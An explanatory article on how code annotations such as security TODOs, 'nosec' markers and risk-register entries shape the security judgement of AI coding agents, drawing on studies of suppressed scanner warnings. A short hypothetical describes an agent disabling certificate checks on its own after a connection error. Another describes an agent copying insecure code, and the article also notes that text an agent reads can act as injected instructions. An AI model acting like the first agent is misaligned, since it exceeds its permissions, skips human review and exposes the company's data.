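# How accepted-risk annotations in code affect the security judgement of AI agents

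## What are accepted-risk annotations, and how does an AI agent come to read them?

Developers often know about weaknesses in their software long before they fix them. Repairs take time, so a team will postpone some repairs, tolerate some weaknesses, and switch off warnings that it considers mistaken or unimportant. Someone usually records these decisions in a note, and an accepted-risk annotation is any such note in or beside the code. It may be a comment that starts with TODO, a marker that makes a security scanner skip a line, or an entry in a company's register of risks.

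People wrote these notes for colleagues and tools, but coding agents now read them too. A coding agent is a language model with tools that explores a repository (the store of a project's files and their history) and edits or runs code. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, agents in 2026 run shell commands, install packages, edit files and push changes on their own, and many developers let them do so with the developer's full permissions. When an agent finds a weakness that a person has already accepted, it could report the weakness anyway, ignore it, or treat the code as the project's normal style and write more like it. The agent's response matters because the note may be old, wrong, or true only for the code it is attached to.

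### An invented example

Take an invented company whose stock-keeping program contains this line of Python:

```python
r = requests.get(url, verify=False)  # nosec B501, accepted risk SEC-142, internal network only, review by June 2025
```

The `requests` library calls web services. Over an encrypted connection, it normally checks the server's certificate, a signed file that proves the server's identity. Setting `verify=False` turns this check off. An attacker who gets between the program and the server can then intercept and change the traffic, according to *request-with-no-cert-validation (S501)*, from Astral's documentation for a Python code checker. Bandit, an open-source security scanner for Python, checks for this setting under the number B501. Bandit's *B501* page rates the problem as high severity and lists it as CWE-295, its number in a public catalogue of weaknesses.

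Everything after the hash sign is a comment, which Python ignores. `nosec B501` switches off Bandit's check, and SEC-142 identifies an entry in the company's risk register. "Internal network only" is the reason for tolerating the weakness, and the date is a deadline for reviewing the weakness again.

It is late 2026, well over a year past that deadline. The company asks an agent to review the file and then write a similar client for an outside payment service. The stated reason does not apply to the payment client, because its traffic leaves the internal network. The reason was weak even for the stock program. *Request without certificate validation*, the help page for a similar check in GitHub's own scanner, advises developers never to use `verify=False` and lists safe alternatives. One of these, giving the library the path of a certificate to trust, would work for an internal server whose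 certificate the company issued itself.

### Notes in and beside the code

The samples below are made up, apart from the Rust comment, which comes from the Linux kernel's *Coding Guidelines*.

| Kind | One-line sample | What it does or records |
|---|---|---|
| Security TODO | `# TODO(security): check the token's signature` | A repair that someone put off |
| Risk-acceptance comment | `# Risk accepted, SEC-207: no login rate limit, VPN users only` | A decision to tolerate a weakness |
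| Suppression marker for Bandit | `# nosec B501` | Silences one check on this line |
| Suppression marker for Semgrep | `# nosemgrep: RULE_ID` | Makes the scanner ignore a match with one rule |
| Suppression marker for SonarQube | `// NOSONAR` | Silences every check on this line |
| Suppression marker in Java | `@SuppressWarnings("java:S4830")` | Silences one check on a class, method or variable |
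| Suppression marker for ESLint (JavaScript) | `// eslint-disable-next-line no-eval` | Silences one check on the next line |
| Rust safety comment | `` // SAFETY: `p` is valid by the safety requirements. `` | An argument that risky-looking code is correct |
| Triage record | `Dismissed as "Mitigated": firewall blocks this route` | A decision about one scanner alert |
| Risk register entry | `SEC-142: certificate check off; owner: head of IT; review June 2025` | A risk, its owner and its treatment |
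| VEX statement | `not_affected: vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | Whether a known vulnerability affects a product |

A TODO comment can be a reminder to add or delete a feature, or a request that someone look into a possible problem. *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) treats such comments as a common form of self-admitted technical debt, meaning a shortcut or defect that developers acknowledge in a comment, commit message, issue or pull request (a proposed change that awaits review). If the shortcut is a security weakness left for later, it is also security debt. Wang and colleagues judged 46.7% of the TODOs in popular Java projects to be of poor quality.

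Risk acceptance, in the strict sense, is a decision by someone with authority to tolerate a stated risk, within a stated scope and often until a stated date. A risk-acceptance comment is a report of such a decision, whereas a reader can infer from a TODO only that somebody noticed something. But anyone who can edit the file can type "risk accepted", whether or not anyone made that decision.

Static analysers such as Bandit, Semgrep, SonarQube and ESLint look for defects in code without running it. A finding is a weakness that the tool reports at one place in the code, and a suppression marker is a comment, annotation or setting that tells the tool not to report that finding. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a suppression in code as a triple of the file, the line and the kind of warning. The analyser needs only these three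 things. If the suppression's author, reason or expiry date is recorded at all, it is in free text that the analyser does not use.

Annotations also vary in how much they suppress. A bare `# nosec` silences everything Bandit would report on the line. Bandit's *Configuration* page recommends naming the check, because a bare marker would also hide a different vulnerability that someone may later add to the line. *Editing issues*, from SonarQube's maker, SonarSource, discourages `NOSONAR` because a developer using it to silence a formatting complaint may also hide a critical vulnerability. The markers differ by language, and SonarSource's *Tracking in-line suppression comments* lists rules that find them, including `@SuppressWarnings` in Java and `noqa` in Python. For JavaScript, Oxc's *Inline ignore comments*, the manual of a tool that also accepts ESLint's markers, presents them as exceptions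 for places where a generally correct rule does not fit.

Rust's safety comment differs from the other annotations because it admits no weakness, so strictly it is not an accepted-risk annotation. Rust normally guarantees that a program handles memory correctly, but inside an `unsafe` block the programmer takes on part of that responsibility. The kernel's guidelines require a comment before every such block to explain why the code is safe. This comment appears in the same place as an accepted-risk annotation and looks much like one.

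### Records that live outside the code

Teams also record decisions in systems that a reader of the source file never sees. On GitHub, a user with write access can dismiss a scanner's alert without changing the code. According to GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts*, the dismissal applies to all branches (parallel versions) of the project, GitHub stores the reason, and the same code raises no alert at the next scan. In August 2026, GitHub introduced a separate label, described in *Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason*, for vulnerabilities that remain in the code while something outside it, such as a web application firewall or a network policy, reduces the risk. An outside protection that people rely on to make a weakness tolerable is called a compensating control.

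Risk registers work at the level of the organisation and track, among other things, residual risk. NIST, the US standards agency, defines this in its *residual risk* glossary entry as the portion of risk that remains after security measures. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) borrows a finer distinction from a business framework. Inherent risk is the risk before management does anything, target residual risk is the amount the organisation is prepared to accept, and actual residual risk is the amount that remains, which should be no greater than the target. In the invented company, the inherent risk is that someone intercepts the stock program's traffic, the compensating control is the internal network, and the residual risk is an attacker who is already inside that network.

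VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a machine-readable way to state whether a known vulnerability affects a product. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, allows four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. A "not affected" status must include a reason, either in free text or from a list of five, while an "affected" status must include a statement about what to do.

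The list of reasons is strict. For instance, "Inline mitigations already exist" requires protections built into the product that an attacker cannot get around and a user cannot switch off. An internal network would not qualify, though it fits GitHub's "Mitigated" label well enough. None of the four VEX statuses means "affected, and we have accepted the risk". "Affected" is therefore the only VEX status that the triage tool DefectDojo keeps as an active finding.

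### Assurance and acceptance

An acceptance is a note that the code is unsafe and that someone tolerates the risk. It can look like an assurance, which is a note that the code is safe.

Bandit's `# nosec` marker is used for both assurances and acceptances. Bandit's documentation offers it for lines where the finding is a false positive and for lines that are "acceptable for some other reason". The documentation's sample silences a warning about MD5, an outdated hash function. It is an assurance because, according to the comment above it, the hash plays no part in security and the data does not come from users. A real `# nosec` in OpenDev's *Enable try_except_pass Bandit test*, a code change in which the program deliberately ignores an error, is also an assurance. The developer explains in a comment that the error is expected and that ignoring it creates no security issue. The invented example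 `nosec B501, accepted risk SEC-142` is an acceptance, but Bandit has no separate category for acceptances.

Other tools distinguish false positives from accepted risks. SonarSource uses "False positive" for cases where the analysis is mistaken and "Accepted" for problems that the team means to fix later. In C and related languages, a developer can record either status in the code but must include a comment. The manual's sample comment for both statuses is "just because I can", so requiring a comment does not guarantee a reason. With Semgrep's *Developer exception requests*, a developer replies to the scanner's comment on a pull request with `/fp` to argue that a finding is false or `/ar` to argue that the risk is acceptable, and an administrator approves or refuses the request.

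Much of the evidence about AI models depends on this distinction. Suppose researchers take vulnerable code and add a comment claiming that an earlier function has already cleaned the input. The comment is framing, which means text that suggests a conclusion about the code without changing the code. This comment is also false, so a model that believes it gets the facts wrong. If the model finds the weakness without the comment but misses it with the comment, the result is an induced miss.

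Unlike a false comment, the annotation "accepted risk SEC-142" may be true, and it comes close to naming the weakness. It doesn't change whether certificate checking is off, but it is relevant to whether to report the problem again, how urgently, and whether the acceptance still holds. A model that doesn't report the weakness may have overlooked it, or may have recognised it and deferred to the decision. A simple count of missed findings cannot distinguish these cases.

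Experiments with false assurances are therefore evidence about acceptances only by analogy, and agents could handle acceptances better or worse than those experiments suggest. An acceptance identifies the weakness, which should make it easier to find. But it also invokes an authority that a bare "this is safe" lacks, which might make an agent more likely to dismiss the weakness.

In practice, the two often appear together. "Internal network only" is an assurance, a factual claim, that forms part of an acceptance. If someone moves the stock server to a public address, the claim becomes false and the acceptance loses its basis, even though the line of code hasn't changed.

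### An analyser, a person and a model

When Bandit finds `nosec B501` in the invented line, it drops the matching finding, even after the review date has passed, because it does not check the date. Semgrep still creates a finding for a line with its own marker, but files it as "Ignored". It also lets an organisation disable such markers altogether.

A person who reads the note can look up SEC-142, see that the date has passed, and ask the network team whether "internal" is still true. She can also skip these checks, and old markers do accumulate. Hu and colleagues found that 50.8% of suppressions in ten Python projects no longer affected any warning.

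A language model receives the marker and the code as text in the same sequence. No built-in rule gives `nosec` a fixed effect, so its influence depends on the model's training, its instructions and the other text in its context. This leaves room for better judgement than Bandit's, since a model with access to today's date can detect that June 2025 has passed. But nobody can learn from a manual how the model will behave.

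A harness is the ordinary software around a model that selects code, calls the model, and filters and reports its findings. If the harness runs Bandit first and passes on only what Bandit reports, the suppression removes the finding before the model starts.

### How a comment gets into the context

A model works from its context, which is all the text it receives or reads before it answers. For the review of the stock program, an agent would typically fill it like this:

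1. The harness starts the context with standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. It may add rules files such as `AGENTS.md`, which OWASP describes as silently steering every later generation.
2. The model asks for a tool, for example a search for `requests.get` across the repository.
3. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context. Search tools commonly return whole lines, so a comment at the end of a matching line comes along. An explanation on the line above may stay behind.
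4. The model asks to open the file, and the harness adds its text, or a part of it if the file is long. Comments come with the code unless the harness strips them out.
5. The model answers, edits or searches again, with everything so far still in view. A search for "SEC-142" might turn up further lines that cite the same entry.

None of these steps includes the register entry or a dismissal on GitHub. An agent sees those records only if someone has given it access to the systems that hold them and it checks them. So the agent reliably gets the comment, which anyone could have typed, but often lacks the record of who decided what.

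OWASP is concerned with attackers who exploit the text an agent reads, because issue texts, README files and error messages can all work as instructions. An accepted-risk annotation usually has an honest author, but it reaches the agent in the same way.

### Reviewing, writing and acting

How the annotation can affect the agent's work depends on the agent's job. In the review of the stock program, the agent is an AI reviewer, a language model with or without tools that looks for weaknesses in code. The annotation's effect can be measured by checking whether the reviewer's report includes B501, at what severity, and whether it mentions the lapsed date.

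When the company asks for the payment client, the new code is what to measure. Nobody has pointed the agent to the stock program, but the agent will find it if it searches for existing clients. The program then serves as an insecure exemplar, which is existing vulnerable code that resembles what the agent is asked to write. The agent might copy `verify=False`. If it also copies the comment, the new code will be marked as an accepted risk even though nobody accepted that risk for payments. Agents also write code when they make repairs. For example, a user can assign a scanner alert to GitHub's Copilot agent, which, according to GitHub, explores the codebase, generates a fix, checks it and opens a pull request.

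An agent can also act directly on a running system, using commands and credentials, instead of proposing a code change. Suppose the company asks an agent to fetch stock figures and the connection fails with a certificate error. The agent has read that SEC-142 accepts unchecked certificates on the internal network, so it turns off the check and tries again. A colleague could have objected to a pull request before it took effect, but here the data has already gone over the unchecked connection.

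## Do developers' security TODOs point to real weaknesses?

An agent that reads `# TODO(security): check the token's signature` learns that somebody once thought a check was missing. It is still unclear how often such notes are right. Researchers in the two main studies collected security notes and sorted them by type of weakness, and those in the second study also compared the notes with scanner output. Neither group established whether the code beside each note was exploitable.

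### Two hundred notes from open-source projects

In *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?*, Díaz Ferreyra, Shahin and colleagues (2024) started from an existing collection of 94,455 comments, commit messages, issue sections and pull requests, of which other researchers had labelled 8,812 as self-admitted technical debt. The team searched those 8,812 items for 288 security keywords, such as "leak" and "thread-safe", and found 546 candidates. Two team members then read every candidate separately and judged whether it could indicate a security flaw. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After settling their differences, they kept 201 items, or 2.3% of the admitted debt.

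| Source | Admitted debt | Keyword candidates | Kept as security notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code comments | 4,071 | 180 | 29 |
| Commit messages | 747 | 45 | 33 |
| Issue sections | 3,276 | 284 | 123 |
| Pull requests | 718 | 37 | 16 |
| Total | 8,812 | 546 | 201 |

Code comments, the source an agent is most likely to read, had the lowest yield. Only 29 of the 180 candidate comments were confirmed as security-related, partly because words like "hack" and "hash" often have nothing to do with security. Most of the security notes were in issues, which an agent may never see.

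Mock, Forrer and Russo (2024) ranked the sources differently in *Where do developers admit their security-related concerns?* They inspected 2,559 items from four projects in an industrial setting and found code comments the most reliable source. In those projects, commit messages with security keywords mostly announced repairs, such as "fix search engine for XSS". Some of the 201 notes also announce repairs, such as the commit message "Fix open file leak in log cleaner integration tests", which suggests that the leak has been fixed.

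### What the notes are about

The 2024 team matched the notes to 25 types of weakness in the CWE catalogue, eight of which were on MITRE's 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous. The most common were race conditions, where the timing of operations makes them interfere with each other, with 34 notes. Next were memory-buffer errors with 31, resource leaks with 18, and missing input validation with 15. Another 69 notes, about a third of the total, were too vague to classify. In one, a developer commented on a pull request that "The original logic looks not safe".

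A note's type shows what the developer was worried about, but it doesn't confirm a vulnerability. Many of these notes describe ordinary reliability bugs. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues filed "Memory leak from the main thread on shutdown" under buffer errors, but such a leak would rarely help an attacker, because the operating system reclaims a program's memory when it exits. In one note filed under cross-site scripting, the developer explains that an odd prefix in the program's output is deliberate and prevents an attack, so the note describes a protection rather than a weakness. The researchers call for further work to check whether the notes refer to vulnerable code.

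*Evidence is All We Need* (2024) provides some indirect evidence that notes and defects occur together. In all the datasets, methods (named blocks of code) with admitted debt tended to have more bugs than methods without it. But this result covers bugs and debt of every kind, and complicated code may attract both.

### Why developers write them, and what worries them

The 2024 team also surveyed 222 people with open-source experience, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and not screened for security expertise. Almost 90% had written security notes at some point, though a third of all respondents did so only rarely. Most of those who wrote notes said they did it because security matters to them or because they believe it prevents risks. When asked for other motives, 51 mentioned helping colleagues find and fix shaky code, 40 wanted to promote a security culture, and 10 wrote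 reminders to themselves. Another 17 cited regulations and standards, the closest motive to formal risk management. None of the study's nine motives was to record that somebody had approved a risk.

Respondents split evenly on whether security notes introduce risks into the software. When asked which risks they could imagine, 131 people said the notes could help attackers, and one called such notes a "roadmap" for exploiting vulnerabilities. Thirty-eight worried that incorrect notes could create a false sense of security or send colleagues looking for vulnerabilities that don't exist. Incorrect notes are a risk for agents too, since an agent can waste effort on a false note or base further work on it.

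### Comparing the comments with scanners

In *Reading Between the Code Lines*, Díaz Ferreyra, Mock and colleagues (2026) examined whether debt comments contain information that static analysers miss. They took 3,279 C and C++ functions with debt comments directly above them from Big-Vul, a dataset built for vulnerability research. The same 288 keywords produced 361 candidates, and two authors with security experience kept 135. The two often disagreed at first about whether a comment hinted at a security flaw, and their kappa of 0.34 was much lower than in the earlier study.

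The team then ran three analysers, with default settings, on the 135 functions. Semgrep flagged none of them. Flawfinder, which looks for calls to functions known for security problems, flagged 24. A research tool called CWE Heuristics, which matches code against the examples of bad code in MITRE's catalogue, flagged 113. Together the tools flagged 114 functions, or 84%.

This is weak evidence that the comments are right, because the team scanned only functions with security comments and so had no baseline. If CWE Heuristics flags most C functions, 84% is unremarkable. The older finding that more than 55% of debt comments in Chromium accompany insecure code probably has the same weakness, because it comes from the paper that introduced CWE Heuristics.

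The tools also seldom reported the problem that a comment described. The 115 comments that could be assigned a weakness type covered 33 types. The tools reported 24 types, only four of which also appeared in the comments. When a tool and a comment flagged the same function, about 6% of the pairs of types were judged closely related and 86% unrelated. An operator-precedence mistake and a race condition, for example, are unrelated.

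Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues conclude that comments complement scanners. For 21 functions, the comment was the only sign of a possible weakness, as with "TODO: Validate the QName" and "TODO: Should check and handle checksum." Their conclusion is plausible for the comments in this group that concern race conditions and leaks, which depend on how the program runs and are hard for static analysers to detect. But the overlap between comments and scanner warnings would also be low if many comments were out of date or many warnings were false. Someone would have to examine the code itself to tell these explanations apart, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues state that they did not compare how well comments and tools detect vulnerabilities.

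In the other half of the study, they surveyed 72 practitioners experienced with security features and code analysis tools. Participants rated how well scanners and security notes help them understand and fix five types of weakness. Notes had the higher average rating in nine of the ten comparisons, but the only statistically significant difference was for fixing race conditions, where notes scored about half a point higher on a six-point scale. Nearly everyone agreed that notes help them understand the type of problem a scanner has found, but about a quarter tended to disagree that notes help with attack vectors, the ways someone could exploit the problem.

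These ratings are opinions. The study did not compare searches for weaknesses with and without the notes, and the analysers did not use the comments as clues. The survey therefore supports only the claim that people find notes useful for interpreting a warning they already have.

One participant said that debt notes help to show "whether it's a known risk being accepted", a regression or an unfinished repair. Another uses them to work out why nobody has fixed a problem yet and whether a repair is worth the effort. So these practitioners read acceptance into debt notes, as an agent might. This is reasonable if the note is an issue or pull request in which the right person explains the decision, but a one-line TODO rarely includes such an explanation.

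### Vague notes and stale notes

In the TODO study described earlier, Wang and colleagues analysed 2,863 TODOs from 53 Java projects. About 60% named a task, and 40% of those were of poor quality. The rest only drew attention to something, and 57% of those were poor. "TODO: look at this one later" is a typical poor one. A reader can't tell from it what to look for or whether security is involved.

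Developers resolved only 14.5% of the TODOs, after 166 days on average. They removed 17.5% of the deleted TODOs without doing the work. These figures imply that roughly 82% of all the TODOs had no recorded removal. Clear TODOs were resolved faster than poor ones (99 days against 235), but the share resolved did not differ significantly.

The 14.5% is probably an underestimate. The researchers' matching method missed TODOs in renamed files, and their data ended in December 2022, so recent TODOs had little time to be resolved. Studies of admitted debt more broadly have found higher removal rates. The literature review in *FIXME* (2022), a study of database code, cites rates that vary by project from 26% to 64% in one study and from 41% to 91% in another. Removal can also be slow. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) reports a median time to removal of over 490 days for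 several projects. Mock and colleagues observed that developers usually either deal with security comments within about ten releases or leave them almost permanently.

A TODO can also remain in the code after its problem is fixed. In *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2021) built a tool that finds TODOs whose task is already done. One of their examples, from Google's ClusterFuzz project, had been obsolete for over a year. They reported 18 such comments to developers, who confirmed and removed nine. Gao and colleagues warn that a developer who trusts an obsolete TODO may try to do the work again and introduce new bugs. An agent told to clear up old TODOs could make the same mistake.

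### What a reader may infer

The token TODO is fair evidence that someone looked at this code and believed it accepted tokens without checking their signatures. It is also specific enough to test, because a reader can follow the token through the program and see whether anything checks its signature. A comment like "Looks not safe" would be much harder to test.

A security TODO gives little indication of how serious the problem is. The missing check might be in a payroll system or in a test program that never leaves the developer's laptop. MITRE's *CWE-546*, which covers suspicious comments such as TODOs, classes them as an indirect weakness, meaning a quality problem that can make security flaws easier to introduce or harder to detect. GitHub's CodeQL scanner can report these comments, but GitHub's *FIXME comment* documentation lists their severity as only "recommendation".

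The TODO also doesn't prove that the check is missing today. Another developer may have added it in a different file that receives the token first. The project's history can show when the TODO appeared and what has changed since, but the reader still has to inspect the current code.

Even if a TODO has been in the code for three years, its age is weak evidence that the team saw it and decided to accept the risk. Most TODOs in the Java projects stayed in place whether they were clear or useless.

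Even a deliberate delay in fixing a weakness may not be risk acceptance. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) covers 614 security-related review comments from the OpenStack and Qt communities. Defects went unfixed mainly because they were considered not worth fixing at that time or because the developer and the reviewer disagreed. In the first case, people made the decision in ordinary code review and may not have had the authority to accept the risk for the organisation. In the second case, they did not agree to tolerate the defect. Either case could leave the same TODO in the code, and an agent reading it later could not tell which had happened.

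### Why deleting the comments has a cost

MITRE recommends removing comments that suggest bugs or weaknesses before deploying an application. The survey respondents who worried about attackers would probably agree, at least for public code. But deleting the TODO doesn't add the signature check, and it hides a clue from honest reviewers, including AI reviewers, as well as from attackers. GitHub's advice to fix the functionality that the comment indicates is more useful.

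A missing check is hard to see because there is no bad line of code. Rahman and Sakib (2026), in *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*, planted flaws of this kind in a program that moves assets between blockchains. In one version, the program compares an account's public key with the administrator's key, which makes the access control look complete, but never checks that the administrator signed the request. Across five AI models, correct diagnoses rose from 24% without comments to 60% with the original comments, some of which describe the flaw. A real TODO might help less because it may be vaguer than these comments or out of date, but a reviewer who reads one that names the missing signature check knows what to look for.

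## Why do developers suppress security warnings, and do the suppressions stay valid?

A suppression marker, unlike a TODO comment, changes what a scanner reports about the code beside it. The person who adds the marker has usually looked at one warning and decided not to deal with it. The marker stays in effect as other people change the code around it, so it can hide warnings that nobody has ever seen.

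Two large studies examine why developers suppress warnings, and one also tracks the suppressions over time. Most of the warnings in both studies concern style or code quality, so the results apply only partly to security.

### What a suppression hides at each scope

A suppression can cover a line, a block of code such as a method or class, a file or a whole project. A team can also save a baseline, a list of current findings, and have the scanner report only findings that are not on it. The table applies each option to the certificate warning from the invented stock-keeping program. This warning is S501 in Ruff, Astral's code checker for Python.

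| Scope | How a developer might set it | What happens when someone adds another unchecked connection |
|---|---|---|
| Line | `# nosec B501` at the end of the line | Bandit reports it, unless it is on the same line |
| Method or class | `@SuppressWarnings("java:S4830")` above it, in a Java version of the program | No warning if the new code is inside that method or class |
| File | `"stock.py" = ["S501"]` under Ruff's `per-file-ignores` | No warning anywhere in `stock.py` |
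| Project | `skips = ["B501"]` in Bandit's configuration | No warning in any file, including files that don't exist yet |
| Baseline | A saved report of today's findings | A warning, if the scanner can tell the new finding from the old one |

A wide suppression hides warnings about code not yet written because the analyser doesn't record which warning the developer had in mind, and checks only whether a warning is of the suppressed kind and within the covered range. Suppose the company switches off S501 for `stock.py`, and a year later a colleague adds the payment client to that file. Ruff drops the new warning along with the old one, and she gets the same clean report as she would for safe code. An AI-based scanner may not help her, because at least one applies Semgrep's markers without showing how many findings they hid, according to *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*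 (2026).

A baseline avoids this problem only if the scanner matches old findings accurately. If it compares only the file and the kind of warning, it will mistake a second unchecked connection in `stock.py` for the first. If it compares line numbers, a harmless edit further up the file will make it report old findings as new.

Developers can't always limit a suppression to the line that triggers the warning. Java's `@SuppressWarnings` covers a whole declaration, even if the warning concerns a single line inside it. OpenJDK's *Add lint warnings for unnecessary warning suppression*, a proposal from the open-source project that develops Java, calls the annotation a blunt instrument for this reason.

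Python projects often suppress warnings across whole files or the whole project. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,094 popular projects that use at least one of five code checkers. Of the 1,135 projects that used Ruff, 59.4% configured a list of rules to ignore and 36.4% configured exceptions for particular files. Projects most often switched off rules about matters such as line length, which is reasonable to ignore everywhere, but switching off a certificate check everywhere would be much riskier.

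### Why developers suppress warnings

The earlier of the two large studies, *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023), covers 1,425 open-source Java projects that use FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, which look for several hundred known bug patterns. It found suppressions in the configuration files of 168 projects and in the source code of 91. Expanding broad rules into the individual bug patterns they cover gave 8,298 suppressions from configuration files and 2,943 from annotations in the code.

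Two of the researchers then read a random sample of each kind, together with the code it applied to, and judged why the developer had suppressed the warning.

| Reason, as the researchers judged it | Configuration files (368) | Annotations in code (340) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 5% | 4% |
| Technical debt | 27% | 34% |
| Wrong assumption by the tool | 40% | 34% |
| Test code | 7% | 16% |
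| Outside the scope of the analysis | 21% | 11% |

The low share of false positives surprised the researchers, but it depends on a narrow definition. They counted a warning as a false positive only if the tool had misidentified the pattern. If the pattern was present but harmless in that program, or if the suggested fix would have been excessive, they classified the warning under "wrong assumptions". Many developers would call some of those warnings false positives too. Together, the two categories make up 45% of the sampled configuration suppressions and 38% of the annotations.

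About a third of the sampled annotations hid technical debt, meaning that the tool was right and the developer put off fixing the problem. The problem needed only a small repair in 28% of the sample and substantial restructuring in 6%. The researchers inferred the developers' motives from the code rather than asking them.

Hu and colleagues asked some developers why they suppress warnings. They also studied how common suppressions are, how they change over time, how many warnings each one hides, and whether they accidentally hide later warnings. Their main data come from 46 popular open-source Python projects that use Pylint, a general code checker. They also used 46 student projects in Java and JavaScript, which the students had checked with Checkstyle, PMD and ESLint. The students had to fix every useful warning and justify leaving the rest. The researchers counted the remaining warnings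 as suppressed, so the Java and JavaScript results describe coursework rather than suppression markers in professional code.

To find out why developers suppressed warnings, the researchers examined code changes, commit messages and related discussions, and wrote to 35 developers, of whom 11 replied. Across all three languages, 34.4% of the suppressed warnings were false positives, 26.8% were correct warnings that developers decided not to fix, and 21.1% resulted from poor configuration of the tool. The student projects strongly influence these totals. All the configuration cases came from their JavaScript code, and 51 of the 158 false positives came from a single parser that couldn't handle two JavaScript keywords.

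The Python figures better represent working developers. Of 206 suppressed warnings, 100 were correct warnings that developers had decided not to act on, and 63 were false positives. In 73 of those 100 cases, the developers preferred their own coding convention. In another 26, they thought the repair was too much work for too little benefit, and the remaining case concerned unfinished code.

False positives look more important in the newer study than in the 2023 one, mainly because the newer study defines them more broadly. Postponed work looks less common, at about 13% of the Python warnings. But both studies found that developers often suppress warnings they know to be correct, so an agent that finds a bare `# nosec` has no good reason to assume that Bandit was wrong.

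### Suppressions accumulate, and half stop working

The 46 Python projects contained 7,357 suppressions in the code, or about one for every six files. Fourteen projects had none, and Salt alone had 3,200. These counts leave out project-wide filters in configuration files, which 26 of the projects also used.

Hu and colleagues followed ten of the projects over time and found that the number of suppressions generally rose. Sudden drops often had little to do with repairs. One project lost 300 suppressions when its developers deleted 199 files, and another lost many when it switched from Pylint to a different tool. When developers removed a suppression, they usually did so within about a year. Others could stay for years, and some added to the yapf project in April 2015 were still there in August 2023.

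The team also inspected 23 commits that removed suppressions. In nine, the removal was a side effect of a larger change. In eight, the developers removed suppressions that had become useless. In five, they had fixed the underlying problem, so the suppression had served to postpone the repair.

At the end of the study, 952 of the 1,873 suppressions in the ten projects (the 50.8% mentioned earlier) hid no warning. The share varied widely between projects. In Kedro, only 3 of 104 suppressions were useless, compared with 136 of 138 in yapf.

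A marker can become useless because somebody fixes the code and forgets to remove the comment. For example, a developer might suppress a warning about a class's name and later rename the class. But 99 of the useless markers referred to Pylint's `broad-except` check, which warns about code that catches every kind of error, and they became useless because Pylint's developers renamed the check. Renaming the check didn't fix the code, so a useless marker doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem.

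### When a marker hides a warning nobody has seen

To find accidental suppression, Hu and colleagues looked for markers that hid more warnings after a change to the file than before it. They confirmed 59 cases in five of the ten projects. This is probably an undercount, because they compared only the number of warnings, which stays the same when a new warning replaces an old one.

Scope made a large difference. Of the 59 cases, 34 involved a marker for a whole file, 18 a marker for a block, and only 4 a marker for a single line. In one file from Google's ClusterFuzz project, a marker on line 15 originally hid three warnings about access to an internal attribute. It later hid 56 more, all about a different attribute and all at least 264 lines further down.

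A developer who edits the bottom of such a file may never see the marker at the top. In the researchers' breakdown by distance, 969 of 1,130 newly hidden warnings were more than 100 lines from the marker. The paper's introduction gives a total of "at least 184" hidden warnings, however, so these numbers are better read as a rough pattern than as an exact count. In 36 of the 59 cases, one person added the marker and another made the change it affected, and the two changes were 231 days apart on average.

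Six of the markers had been useless before they began to hide new warnings. One was on a method in a web server class. The method never changed, but somebody changed the parent class, which triggered a new Pylint warning about the method that the old marker hid. A marker can therefore start hiding new warnings even if it covers only one line and nobody has touched that code.

### How much of this applies to security?

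Very few of the suppressions in either study concern security. Hu and colleagues found 39 of 7,357 in Python, 14 of 179 in JavaScript and none of 61 in Java. Pylint is not primarily a security tool, so these counts don't show how often developers who run a security scanner suppress its warnings.

Liargkovas and colleagues put 4% of the configuration suppressions in the security category and suggest that developers take such warnings more seriously. This may be true, but their data can't establish it without a count of the security warnings the tools raised. Few of the projects suppressed warnings from Find Security Bugs, a plug-in with 141 security checks, but a project that doesn't run the plug-in has none of its warnings to suppress. Another category, which SpotBugs calls "malicious code", made up 15% of the annotations. Despite the name, it includes many often minor warnings about classes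 that expose their internal data to other code.

*Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of how well AI agents filter out false alarms, nevertheless cites the 50.8% figure in a passage on security scanners. Markers that suppress security warnings probably become useless in the same ways, since security checks also get renamed and improved, and developers also repair insecure code. But the percentage comes from ten Python projects and mostly non-security warnings, so there is no good reason to expect the same number for Bandit.

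There seem to be no comparable counts for markers in Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, or for dismissals in SonarQube. There is some indirect evidence on why developers would want to suppress security warnings. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), a literature review, found that over two-thirds of the papers it reviewed named false positives as a recurring problem. The most common remedy was for a developer to check each warning by hand and put the false ones on an ignore list. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 30 Java projects in which developers never addressed 56% of the security warnings, though they may have ignored many of these without suppressing them.

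The best security evidence on how exceptions age comes from a neighbouring field. Security teams use detection rules, standing searches that raise an alert when something suspicious appears in a computer's logs. If a rule produces too many false alarms, someone adds an exclusion for the harmless activity. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) analysed nine years of changes to a large public collection of these rules. They wrote a fixed test that classifies a change as a new exclusion if the rule's list of exclusions grew and its coverage did not. Their own blind labelling confirmed about 83% of the changes the test flagged.

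Over the nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. Maintainers were no quicker to revisit an exclusion when the rule it applied to was the only one in the collection that covered an attack technique. This last result is the most worrying, because it suggests that people don't review exclusions according to how much damage each one could do.

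Many of the exclusions would also be easy to abuse. Of those that name a file or path, 64.1% would apply to an attacker's program that ran without special privileges, as long as the attacker chose the right filename.

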